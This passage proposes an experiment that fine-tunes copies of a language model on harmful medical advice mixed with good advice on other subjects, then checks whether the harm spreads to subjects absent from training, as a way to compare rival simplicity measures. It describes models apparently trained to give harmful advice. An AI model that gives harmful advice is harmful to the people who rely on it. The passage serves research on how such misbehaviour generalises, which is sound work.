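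An experimenter could compare conflicting measures of simplicity by fine-tuning copies of a model on harmful medical advice together with good advice on one, five or twenty other subjects, then asking about subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. The rule "do harm except in these subjects" gets longer with each exception, while "do harm only in medicine" stays the same length. A forecaster who uses code length should therefore predict, before any training, that harm on the new subjects will fall as exceptions are added, and roughly how many exceptions it will take to disappear. A forecaster who expects the smallest change in behaviour should predict little harm on the new subjects even with one exception. Both forecasts would be wrong for that model if the harm were equally high with one exception and with twenty.
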